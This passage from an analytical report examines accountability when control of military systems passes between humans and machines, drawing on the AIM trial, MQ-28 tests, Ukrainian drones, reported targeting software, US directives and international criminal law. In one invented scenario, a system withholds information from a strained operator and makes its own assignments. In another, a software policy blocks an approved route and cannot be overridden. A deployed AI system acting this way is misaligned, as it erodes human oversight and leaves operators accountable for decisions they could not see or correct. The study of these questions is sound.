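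Investigators also know the outcome, so the officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial now stands out. But a crew hears many suggestions during a fight, and most turn out to be wrong. A year earlier, the frigate USS Stark had held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain. The inquiry into Flight 655 listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire, so the lesson of that attack may have contributed to the airliner's destruction.

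Armed forces could fill some of the gap by recording routine transfers as well as failed ones. The Predator's console had locked up repeatedly before the crash, and records of those lockups could have shown whether pilots matched the levers when they switched consoles. The crew of USS Sides correctly judged the airliner harmless, but their reasoning is on record only because Vincennes shot it down.

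## Military trials and systems in use

Trials let armed forces record successful transfers of control, which accident inquiries rarely cover. In November 2018, at Jervis Bay in Australia, one operator managed 17 uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles during the Autonomous Warrior exercise. Defence scientists later published what the operator controlled, what the machine did without the operator's approval, and where the records failed. Public accounts of newer systems, including armed ones, are much less detailed.

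### One operator and 17 vehicles

The operator used Allied IMPACT (AIM), a system that defence laboratories in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States developed together. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) counts 22 components from 14 organisations, and also credits New Zealand, the fifth member of the research partnership behind AIM.

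The operator didn't steer the vehicles. As Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, explain, the operator called a "play", a term from American football for a set of moves that a team has learned in advance. A play worked roughly like this:

1. The operator chooses a task, such as "inspect a point" or "search an area".
2. AIM proposes a vehicle and a plan. The operator can ask why it chose that vehicle and see how it rated the others.
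3. A separate module called COMPACT checks the plan against stored policies. At the trial these mostly kept vehicles out of each other's way.
4. The operator approves the plan, and the vehicle carries it out while AIM monitors progress.

Calling a play transfers only part of the control, because the operator hands over the route and the driving but still decides what the vehicle is for. AIM also did some things that the operator never approved but that commanders had authorised in advance as part of the system's design.

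| What AIM did | Example | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Acted by itself | Sent vehicles with no task to patrol the base | Command, before the trial |
| Recommended | Chose a vehicle and plan for a play | The operator, each time |
| Guided | Took the operator through the steps before a weapon release | The operator, with a superior authorising the attack |
| Informed | Briefed the operator and answered questions | Nobody, although its designers had decided what it would report |

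If a vehicle lost contact, it could finish its task and return to a set position. So although one person was at the controls, other people had already decided what several of the vehicles would do at a given moment.

The scientists ran six live trials covering smuggling, unit protection and an attack on a base. An experienced AIM operator controlled the system while seven military experts from four countries watched and rated it. In seven simulated trials, the experts operated the system themselves and worked through 35 tasks in an hour.

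On average, the operators completed more than 92 per cent of the mission. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a question from their commander, and more than 95 per cent of their answers were correct. When they were busy, they dropped some less important tasks. Six of the seven experts thought AIM could reduce the number of people needed, and all seven thought it could speed up responses.

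Gaetjens and colleagues say a single AIM operator could replace upwards of 68 people, because one uncrewed vehicle usually takes a team of about four. That figure is 17 vehicles multiplied by four. Nobody compared the operator with a team of 68, and only six of the 17 vehicles were real. AIM also relied on another person, a sensor operator, to watch the pictures from the vehicles and report what was in them. This matters for accountability because whoever watches the pictures does much of the identifying.

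The average response to an intruder took longer than the ninety seconds operator B had to answer the patrol vessel, but the tasks differ because responding to an intruder could mean sending a vehicle to look. Pongracic and colleagues list weapon engagement accuracy among their measures, but their published results include no figure for it. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can keep many vehicles busy, but it shows little about how well that person decides when to fire.

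### Nine steps before a weapon release

Before AIM released a weapon, a module called the Authority Pathway took the operator through nine required steps. Canadian defence researchers designed the module after early simulator trials in which members of a six-person drone crew often lost track of the situation and didn't consider the rules of engagement when they attacked.

In the Canadian design, the crew first completes a checklist to confirm what the target is, then asks a superior, called the tasking authority, for permission to use force. While planning the shot, the crew estimates the harm to civilians and their property. It then asks separately for permission to release the weapon. Somebody has to keep the target in view throughout. The superior can refuse either request and tell the crew what to fix before it asks again.

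The two requests separate the decision to attack from the release of the weapon, and the crew has to learn more between them. On the patrol vessel, B decided both with one answer. In AIM, a human superior judged whether an attack complied with the law of armed conflict, which Gaetjens and colleagues say makes it clear how to trace responsibility.

The steps make it clear who gave permission, but they can't guarantee that the answers are right. A completed checklist shows that somebody confirmed the target, but a crew that has mistaken a fishing boat for an attacker can still complete every step in the correct order. The superior also relies mostly on what the crew and the software report about the target, so a mistake in the first step may go uncorrected through both requests.

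### Records that disagreed

Three other parts of AIM reported or recorded what happened:

- Narrative briefed the operator through an on-screen human figure, with maps and explanations. It also answered questions about the vehicles and about AIM's recommendations.
- Provenance recorded how a piece of information had changed, what had changed it, and which person or program was responsible.
- DARRT recorded the trial itself. Observers could bookmark a moment when the operator struggled and return to it afterwards.

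A record like Provenance might have preserved the patrol vessel's decision to rule out distress and the rule behind it. B could have learned of that decision from Narrative, but only if B had asked or Narrative's designers had included it in the briefing.

At the trial, these modules were not always consistent. The Authority Pathway once failed to update during an engagement. Narrative also described an engagement that the Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. When several engagements were in progress, operators couldn't always tell which one the Authority Pathway referred to. Gaetjens and colleagues warn that a mistake with this tool could leave an operator liable for war crimes.

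If investigators found the same mismatch after a real attack, the weapon might have fired without approval. Or a superior might have approved the attack, but the screen updated late or Narrative described the wrong event. Different people could be accountable in each case. To tell which happened, investigators would need a common clock and a rule, set beforehand, about which module holds the official record of approval.

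Operators also could not acknowledge messages in AIM, and some messages arrived without an alert. The log could show that AIM had sent a warning but not whether anyone had read it. Gaetjens and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to hold an operator accountable on the basis of such a log. An "acknowledge" button would at least prove that the operator had received the message.

AIM's developers built it for research, not deployment, and had little time to integrate modules from several countries. The faults therefore show how records in such a system can become inconsistent, but not how often a finished product would fail.

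### The method behind the Australian study

Gaetjens and colleagues wanted to know what ethical problems might arise if armed forces developed AIM into something they could use. They applied a method that grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes how participants used an online platform to post claims about what military AI should or shouldn't do, add evidence for and against each claim, and vote on them. The organisers encouraged participants to post ideas they doubted or disagreed with.

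The organisers sorted the results into 20 topics under five questions: who is responsible for AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record what it does. They also produced a checklist, a table for rating risks, and a template for a legal and ethical plan that contractors would write for larger, riskier programmes. The method represents the participants' views and is not official Australian policy.

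One weakness is that its "accountability" topic covers only whether a system records and explains its decisions. Gaetjens and colleagues found this too narrow and suggested adding the question of who answers for the outcome. An army could satisfy the original topic with a perfect log and still disagree about whom to call before an inquiry.

Kate Devitt worked on both the method and the study, so the study isn't an independent test of the method. One person did most of the work in about eight weeks, by reading documents, interviewing experts and watching a demonstration of AIM. The study is useful for the questions it raises, several of which the Australian Department of Defence would have to answer before fielding such a system.

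### Who would answer for a future AIM

Gaetjens and colleagues recommend that the department write an accountability framework, and list what it should settle:

- Which decisions may the machine make alone, and who answers for them?
- What must a person know about how the machine reached a recommendation, and how it will carry it out, before it is fair to hold them accountable for approving it?
- Should engineers and designers share the responsibility?
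- Does the operator's rank match the number of decisions made in the operator's name?
- Can a run of small, low-risk decisions add up to one that a person should approve?

The question about rank arises because one operator might do work that used to take dozens of people. Someone who approves a human team's plan can rely on the chain of people who assessed it, even without knowing the details, but an operator who approves a machine's plan may have no such chain to rely on.

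The study describes two ways of assigning responsibility. Defence could spread it over everyone whose choices contributed to the outcome. That would give designers a reason to think about misuse early, but could also make them moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. Alternatively, Defence could treat the operator as the machine's commander, who answers for what it does even when it acts alone. This fits the existing hierarchy and gives an inquiry an identifiable person to hold responsible, but it is fair only if the operator has the training and seniority of a commander.

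Seniority and training may not be enough to justify treating an AIM operator as a commander. The commander of a human team can ask a sergeant about their concerns, move an unreliable corporal to another job, and delay an operation until the team is ready. An AIM operator could do few of these things, because other people chose the software and its settings. Treating the operator as a commander would therefore work best for decisions about the mission, with someone more senior accountable for the choice to rely on that software.

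The study suggests rating decisions by risk and requiring a person to approve those above a certain level, but it doesn't specify how much that person must know. Rating by risk seems sensible for a single choice, such as which drone inspects a beach. It works less well for identification, which looks like routine sorting even though someone may later fire on the result.

### When a stressed operator sees less

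Researchers at the Australian laboratory were also working on ways to estimate an operator's mental load from voice and eye movements. If the estimated load was high, a future system could reduce the detail on the screen, delay some messages and start a handover itself by taking over routine tasks.

In one of the study's seven invented scenarios, a tired operator is in the middle of a complicated play during a busy exercise. The system detects the strain, shortens its notifications and begins assigning vehicles by itself. The operator had earlier sent some of the best-placed vehicles on unimportant jobs, and the system has a rule against reassigning any vehicle the operator has already tasked. So when urgent tasks arrive, the system gives them to less suitable vehicles.

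The system displays each assignment it chooses on the screen, but the operator is too busy to look. By the time the operator catches up, correcting the assignments would disrupt missions already under way. The operator lets the missions continue, and several fail. An alert operator in the same exercise keeps control of the assignments and does much better.

The system took over with the operator's earlier assignments in place, then added its own, which the operator inherited on resuming control. The system had shortened its notifications because it estimated that the operator couldn't take in much more information. A log would still show that the system had notified the operator of each choice and that the operator had let the missions continue, which would look like consent.

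Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether an operator in this position can be accountable for a bad outcome, but do not answer the question. A reasonable answer would depend on when the operator could still have intervened. Blaming someone for missing a message that the system withheld or shortened would be unfair. The people who decided which information to withhold, and at what level of strain, should explain that choice. The operator might still be accountable for assignments made before the strain began.

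If a weapon system judges that an operator is overloaded, it could send its requests to fire to someone else instead, a simple safeguard that the study doesn't test. Giving the same operator a shorter request would make approval easier to get but weaker as a check. The system should also tell the operator what it has concluded about their mental state, as the study recommends, because the estimate could be wrong. In another of the study's scenarios, the software misreads the speech of women and non-native English speakers because its training recordings came mostly from white men who were native speakers.

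### Authority that doesn't pass with the vehicle

In another scenario, control of a drone passes between two fictional countries. Dragonia's drone joins a joint mission, and the software allocates it to an operator from Aldova. The drone must still follow Dragonia's rules of engagement. The troops it is covering chase their enemy across a border, where those rules don't allow the drone to operate. The operator must either break the rules or leave the troops without cover.

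The Aldovan operator can steer the drone but has no right to send it where the troops need it. Nobody thought about the border because the software transferred control automatically and nothing required anyone to check. When one sailor relieves another, the handover includes outstanding orders. A transfer of a vehicle should likewise include the limits on its use. The receiving operator should see those limits before accepting the vehicle, while another is still available.

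In a third scenario, the operator has the right to act but lacks the ability. A drone needs to cross a corner of civilian airspace to reach an urgent mission in time. Air traffic control agrees, but COMPACT blocks the route, and the operator can't find out why or override it. The drone takes the longer route and arrives after the mission has ended. It would be strange to blame the operator for approving the only route the software allowed.

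An override would solve this case, but a person could also use it to ignore a rule that protects civilians. Armed forces could allow overrides for some policies and not others, and require the operator to record a reason. Someone would then have to decide, preferably before a battle, which policies operators could override.

Nobody has run these scenarios with real operators. They are good at exposing missing rules but can't show how often the problems would arise.

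### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Royal Australian Air Force is testing Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an armed uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft and will raise some of the same questions. On 8 December 2025 it fired a missile for the first time and destroyed a target drone. According to Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026), a crewed Super Hornet fighter supplied the targeting data and an E-7A, a crewed early-warning aircraft, provided command and control.

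OKDiario's *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat made its first appearance at Farnborough*, from a Spanish news site, gives a fuller sequence. The Super Hornet detected and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation through the E-7A, and fired the missile. If that is right, the functions were divided between two crews and an uncrewed aircraft.

Dividing the work this way lets the crewed aircraft stay further from danger, but it also separates the people who give permission from those who found the target. An E-7A crew that saw only a symbol supplied by the Super Hornet would be in much the same position as Rear Admiral Less, who relied on the Vincennes's label. The test carried little risk of this because everyone knew the target was a drone on a test range. The shot showed that the aircraft could pass the data and the permission between them, but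 not how well the crews would identify an unknown aircraft.

Control may also pass between crews during a flight, for example from a ground crew that launches the MQ-28 to an aircrew that directs it in combat. Defense News doesn't say whether this happened in December, or whether the E-7A's crew could steer the MQ-28 or only tell it to fire. Steering and ordering fire are separate kinds of authority, so after a mistaken attack, one crew may have permitted the shot while another could have turned the aircraft away.

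Neither news account describes what the crews saw before the launch, how much time passed between the permission and the shot, or who could have aborted it. A public record for such a test could list these details without revealing how the missile works.

The programme has moved quickly since then. Military Times' *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut* (2026) reports that the aircraft flew with F-35s and other crewed jets in June 2026 during Valiant Shield, an exercise in the western Pacific. Boeing says it was the first uncrewed aircraft of its type to join a multinational exercise of that kind. The US Air Force awarded contracts that month for two similar aircraft, from Anduril and General Atomics.

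The MQ-28 has also dropped a guided bomb, as Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reports. Targets will be harder to identify in ground attacks, because vehicles and buildings often have civilians in or near them.

Australia is considering a fleet with at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. Somebody will have to direct all the uncrewed aircraft, though not necessarily one pilot for every three. BAE Systems has shown a helmet meant to help pilots manage more data, which addresses how information is displayed. But requests can also arrive faster than one person can judge them, as the earlier calculation for several vehicles showed.

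### Keeping the weapon but delegating the flying

In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026), who serves in the Australian Defence Force, imagines how humans and autonomous aircraft might divide control in combat. In the scenario, an F-35 pilot leads several MQ-28s against enemy air defences. When a new missile battery appears, the MQ-28s recommend changing their formation and pointing their sensors elsewhere. The mission commander sets limits and lets them carry out the small manoeuvres, but keeps authority over lethal force and the order of the attack.

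This is a partial transfer in which the machine controls everything except the use of force. Visser concludes that the human commander remains responsible for the effects and the risk. That is clear in principle and close to what most armies would want.

But sensors pointed at the new battery can't watch other areas. If the MQ-28s leave a road unwatched, the commander may approve an attack without knowing that a bus has driven onto it. The commander would also have authorised the sensor change, but as a small flying adjustment, without considering what it might hide. Visser wants confidence indicators and repeated joint training so that pilots know when to trust the aircraft. A display that showed which areas nobody had looked at recently would also help.

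### Drones that lose their link near the target

Enemy jamming can cut the link between an operator and a drone at any time, and in Ukraine it often does. Visser describes a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun that held back Russian troops for months. A person operated it remotely and so controlled its use of force for as long as the link worked.

Ukrainian forces have also used small attack drones with software that can finish an attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot flies towards the target by video and marks it on the screen. The software then steers to keep the marked object in the centre of the picture. If jamming or a hill blocks the link, the drone continues towards the object the pilot chose.

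The machine takes over tracking and the final approach, but the pilot still identifies and selects the target and decides whether to attack, as with a cruise missile. In another of Visser's scenarios, pilots whose communications links are poor decide whether to launch, and the missile then refines its own approach and aim point.

The pilot can no longer abort once the link is lost. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for a person to step out of a house. The pilot is accountable for marking a target so close to a house, but not for what appeared afterwards.

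The software can also switch to the wrong object. If a tank drives behind some trees and a tractor comes out, the drone may follow the tractor. The pilot did not choose the tractor or the moment of the switch, and may never learn that it happened. Responsibility then depends partly on whether testers tried the software with similar vehicles and told the pilots the result.

The drone destroys itself on impact, along with any footage from after the link failed. The ground station may keep the earlier video, and another drone may film the explosion. Investigators could then establish what the pilot marked, but not always what the drone hit or why. A designer could make the drone turn away if its view of the target became unclear. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires American weapons to stop or seek further input if they can't complete an attack as their users intended.

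This applies only when a person marks the target first. A drone that loses its link and then searches for something to attack also takes over identifying and selecting the target. From the outside, both cases look like a drone that attacked after losing contact, and reports of "autonomous" drones often don't distinguish them.

### Software that nominates targets

Other software, separate from the weapon, searches intelligence and proposes people or places to attack. It does much of the detecting, identifying and selecting of targets, but an officer decides whether to attack, and another crew usually carries out the attack. Visser cites public reporting on Israeli programs that speed up this work while humans keep the authority to decide.

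How much humans check the output of such systems is disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target. The magazine reported that the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the army knew the program was wrong about one time in ten.

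The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. No official inquiry appears to have published findings that settle which account is right.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 180 names an hour, and 18 of them would be wrong if the reported error rate is accurate. Checking that a target is a man would catch almost none of these mistakes, because most civilians whom the software confused with militants would also be men. The statement that a human approves every target is consistent with both the magazine's account and the military's. The officers' approval was only a formality if the magazine is right, but if the military is right, the software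 did little more than gather files for analysts who made their own judgement.

The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a similar decision in a fictional scene. At 2.47 in the morning, an officer receives a recommendation from software supplied by an allied country. The target is one of seven on a list. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the officer has met, spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The software shows a confidence of 0.94, and the officer has ninety seconds to authorise the attack.

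The scene shows how little an approver may know about the work behind a recommendation, though it isn't evidence of how long real reviews take. The confidence figure also sounds safer than it is. If all seven targets had a score of 0.94, the scores were accurate, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one target was wrong would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 per cent. An officer who approved all seven would take that risk even though each request looked nearly certain.

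The officer can't take in sixteen hours of observations in ninety seconds. Like operator B, the officer would need to see the strongest reason to doubt the target, and would also need a way to contact someone who had watched it.

An army that wanted to show its reviews were real could publish totals without naming any target: how long officers spent on each nomination, how many they rejected, and how many later proved wrong. Suppose an audit found that 10 per cent of nominations were mistaken and officers had rejected only 1 per cent. Even if every rejection was correct, they would have approved nine out of ten of the mistaken nominations.

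## Laws and directives that assign responsibility during a transfer

An officer who approves nine out of ten mistaken targets may not have broken any rule, depending on what the law requires of people who approve attacks. Few laws deal directly with the moment when control passes to or from a machine. The most useful public starting point is Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, because it regulates both the design of the weapon and the conduct of the people using it.

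### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It is internal policy, not a law under which a victim could sue. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

Several clauses apply when control changes hands:

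- The rule that a weapon must stop or seek further input covers any attack it can't complete within the time, area and other limits its users intended.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions.
- The interface must be easy for them to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the weapon will take.
- It must also give them transparent feedback on the weapon's status.
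- After the first operational tests, testers must examine new or changed operating modes. A change in how the weapon moves between modes may require them to test the whole system again.

The patrol vessel could have met all of these requirements and still hit a boat in distress. It was inside its patrol area, within its time limit and aiming at an object it had classified as hostile, so nothing would have caused it to end the attack. The clause helps only when a weapon can detect that it is acting outside its users' intentions.

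The directive doesn't specify what an operator must know before firing. One clause requires feedback on status, but the words "hostile, awaiting permission" would meet that requirement without explaining the system's reasoning. Another clause requires technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, but those personnel may include an engineer who reads the log a month later.

The definitions cause a further problem because they determine which weapons need senior approval. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and identify them first. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this requirement.

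The vessel can't fire without permission, so it isn't autonomous under this definition. It is semi-autonomous if operator B "selected" the boat by agreeing to a choice the vessel had already made. Otherwise it fits neither definition. Either way, it doesn't need the senior review, so a manufacturer has a good reason to add an approval button but much less reason to make the approval meaningful.

The directive does give duties to people at every stage, including those who made decisions long before the attack.

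| Who | Duty under the directive | On the patrol vessel |
|---|---|---|
| The senior officials who review autonomous weapons | Verify that operators can exercise judgement and that the design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target | They would probably never see it |
| The service that develops the weapon | Design and test it, arrange a legal review, certify that operators have the right training | The rule that a turn towards the anchorage excludes distress |
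| The commander of forces in the region | Use it only as its design, tests and approval allow | The choice of an anchorage where fishing boats shelter |
| Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it | Take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | Operators A and B, and their commander |

None of these duties covers what A had to tell B at minute 38, so a navy would have to specify that in its own watch procedures.

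### When the link fails

The 2012 directive required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if its communications link failed, it would not attack any target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The 2023 text has no separate clause on lost communications. It lists poor communications and jamming among the causes of "failure", and requires designers to make failures unlikely and limit the harm they cause. It adds that this doesn't mean minimising the risk by never attacking.

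Much of the old rule survives through the definitions, although an engineer has to work it out:

- A drone that loses its link and continues towards the tank its pilot marked is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the tank.
- A drone that loses its link and looks for a target of its own is autonomous, and normally needs the senior review.
- A vessel that loses its link while waiting for permission has to hold fire, because the operator has selected nothing.

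The directive doesn't require the pilot in the first case to be able to abort. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes "fire and forget" missiles. Only a weapon it classes as "operator-supervised" must let a person end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

### The update ordered in 2026

The directive may have changed since its January 2023 update, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. Whether the department met the 3 September deadline is unconfirmed, so the 2023 text is still the safest guide to the wording.

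A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A person who watches and can step in would meet this definition without approving anything beforehand. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to remove a function during a mission, but the requirement also weakens any later claim by the government that the supplier should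 have stopped a faulty system.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

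The official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future, so both accounts could be accurate. If that future arrives, a person's silence would be enough where permission is required now. The log for minute 41 would record neither permission nor an objection. Investigators would have to find out whether B had no objection, had noticed nothing or had left the room.

The definitions are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them instead of starting again. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a larger change that would count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone or missile that delivers the force. The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that only nominates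 targets may fall outside it. Under CSIS's proposal, the officer who gets 20 seconds per nomination could at least cite rules on testing and on what the interface must show.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Breaking the directive could end an officer's career, but it isn't a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crime closest to the patrol vessel case is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove that the person acted, or failed to act despite a duty to prevent the crime, and had the required knowledge and intent. Each of these can be harder to prove when the person inherited the decision.

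| What the prosecutor needs | How an inherited decision weakens it | On the patrol vessel |
|---|---|---|
| An act that contributed to the attack | The person behind the decisive mistake acted long before and chose no particular target | An engineer wrote the rule about turning boats months earlier |
| Knowledge that the target was civilian | The person who acted last saw only the machine's conclusion | B read "hostile" and never learned that the vessel had considered distress |
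| Intent to attack civilians | Each person meant to do something lawful | Everyone wanted to protect the anchorage |
| A duty and a real chance to prevent it | The chance came before anyone knew it was needed, or after it had become useless | A had twelve minutes but no prompt; B had twenty seconds after the launch |

Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. B honestly believed that the boat was attacking, so B would have a complete defence to this charge. Launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians is a separate war crime, but it also requires the attacker to know that the harm will follow, and B expected no civilians.

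The commander is harder to convict than B. Military commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard makes this rule fairly strict. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a vessel can't commit one. If B is innocent because of an honest mistake, the commander can't be convicted under this rule. The prosecutor would have to show that the commander personally committed or assisted a crime, which raises the problem of intent again.

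Someone may still have committed an offence, because military codes also punish negligence. The captain of USS John S. McCain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty although he had not intended the collision. Such a charge requires a duty that the accused neglected. If the watch procedure required A to explain every red dot before leaving, a prosecutor could point to A's remark at minute 38 and show that it fell short. Without such a procedure, A could reasonably say that nobody had ever asked for more. A written handover rule therefore gives both operators and courts a definite standard.

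### Whether knowingly taking a risk is enough

Lawyers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be criminally responsible. Under the Rome Statute, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read the second test as requiring near certainty, which excludes people who merely take a risk. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. It held in 2003 that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one.

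Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined in 2021 whether the crime of attacking civilians can cover people who knowingly accept the risk of hitting them. The question matters a great deal for autonomous weapons, because when one kills civilians by mistake, the person who sent it will hardly ever have intended those deaths. If recklessness is enough, a court could convict a commander who had read that a weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks and still sent it to a building site. The same commander would probably be acquitted if the law requires near-certainty that civilians would be hit.

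If the weapon wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle on one launch in 50, the commander runs a 2 per cent risk on each launch. Over 100 launches, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The commander can therefore be almost sure that the campaign will kill civilians by mistake without being sure about any one attack. Criminal trials normally concern one attack at a time, so the commander could escape liability for every launch under the near-certainty standard.

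The objection to a lower standard is that every army knows its weapons sometimes miss, so if knowing an error rate made a commander reckless, nobody could lawfully fire artillery. But recklessness normally means taking an unjustified risk, so a court would have to consider what else the commander could have done and how often a human crew would have made the same mistake. Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with an idealised human. His warning is fair, and it helps a commander who used the weapon where it does better than a crew, but not one who sent it among bulldozers.

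A recklessness standard suits inherited decisions better than an intent standard because it focuses on the people who approved the classifier or set the ninety-second deadline, and they had time to read the test results. But an official who never reads the results can't knowingly take the risk they describe, so officials would be safer from liability if they didn't read them. To prevent this, courts would need to treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, as some national systems already do.

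### When the state answers instead

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. That includes launching or supervising a weapon, so the software in the weapon doesn't remove the party's responsibility.

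This avoids the question about transfers that is difficult for a criminal court. It doesn't matter whether A, B or the vessel was identifying the boat at minute 31, because the same navy employed both operators and owned the vessel.

The victim's side still has to show a breach. The protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. A mistake may not be a breach if they made every feasible check. On the patrol vessel, another radio call and an earlier request for permission were both feasible.

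The same facts can therefore help an operator and hurt a state. B's lawyer would argue that B could not have known better with only ninety seconds and a single word on the screen. In a claim against the state, the short deadline and poor display would be evidence that the navy had not done everything feasible. That division seems sensible, since B chose neither the deadline nor the display.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the downing of Flight 655. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who had died, but did not admit legal liability. Because of the settlement, no judge ruled on whether the crew had done enough to identify the aircraft.

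Families also depend on a government to bring such a case, because foreign states usually have immunity in national courts. If the state loses, the treasury pays and the person who wrote the faulty rule does not. State responsibility can provide compensation when the evidence against any one person is weak, but an army would still need its own inquiry to find out what to change.

### The talks in Geneva

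None of these rules was written for machines that choose targets, and many governments want a treaty written specifically for such machines. They have been discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

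At their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, the members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

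Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want.

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the conference |
| About 100 states | Wanted binding rules fairly soon |
| Ukraine | Supported a protocol or was willing to accept one |
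| United States, Russia and Israel | Opposed the proposed approach |
| ICRC | Wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest |

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports the seven-state proposal and the opposition of the three military powers. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian and the Associated Press, adds that Russia drew out the proceedings to prevent stricter limits. Ukraine's position is notable because it is fighting a war in which drones often lose their links, so any limit would hurt it immediately.

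Support is broader outside the convention. In October 2026, a resolution calling for negotiations won the backing of 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly votes by majority, so states that want a treaty could negotiate one there without consensus. The treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the three military powers probably wouldn't join.

### What "judgement and control" would mean at a transfer

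The experts' drafts have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States can agree on these words fairly easily because they leave the amount of control open. Applied to a transfer, they would have to settle at least these points:

- Before a handover, a person sets limits on the targets, area and time, and knows what the machine will do if the link fails.
- At a takeover, the person has enough time and information to reach a different answer from the machine's.
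- If the person holds only the force function, the machine shows what else the target could be and holds fire if no answer comes.
- After the release, somebody can abort, or the time to impact is so short that little can change.

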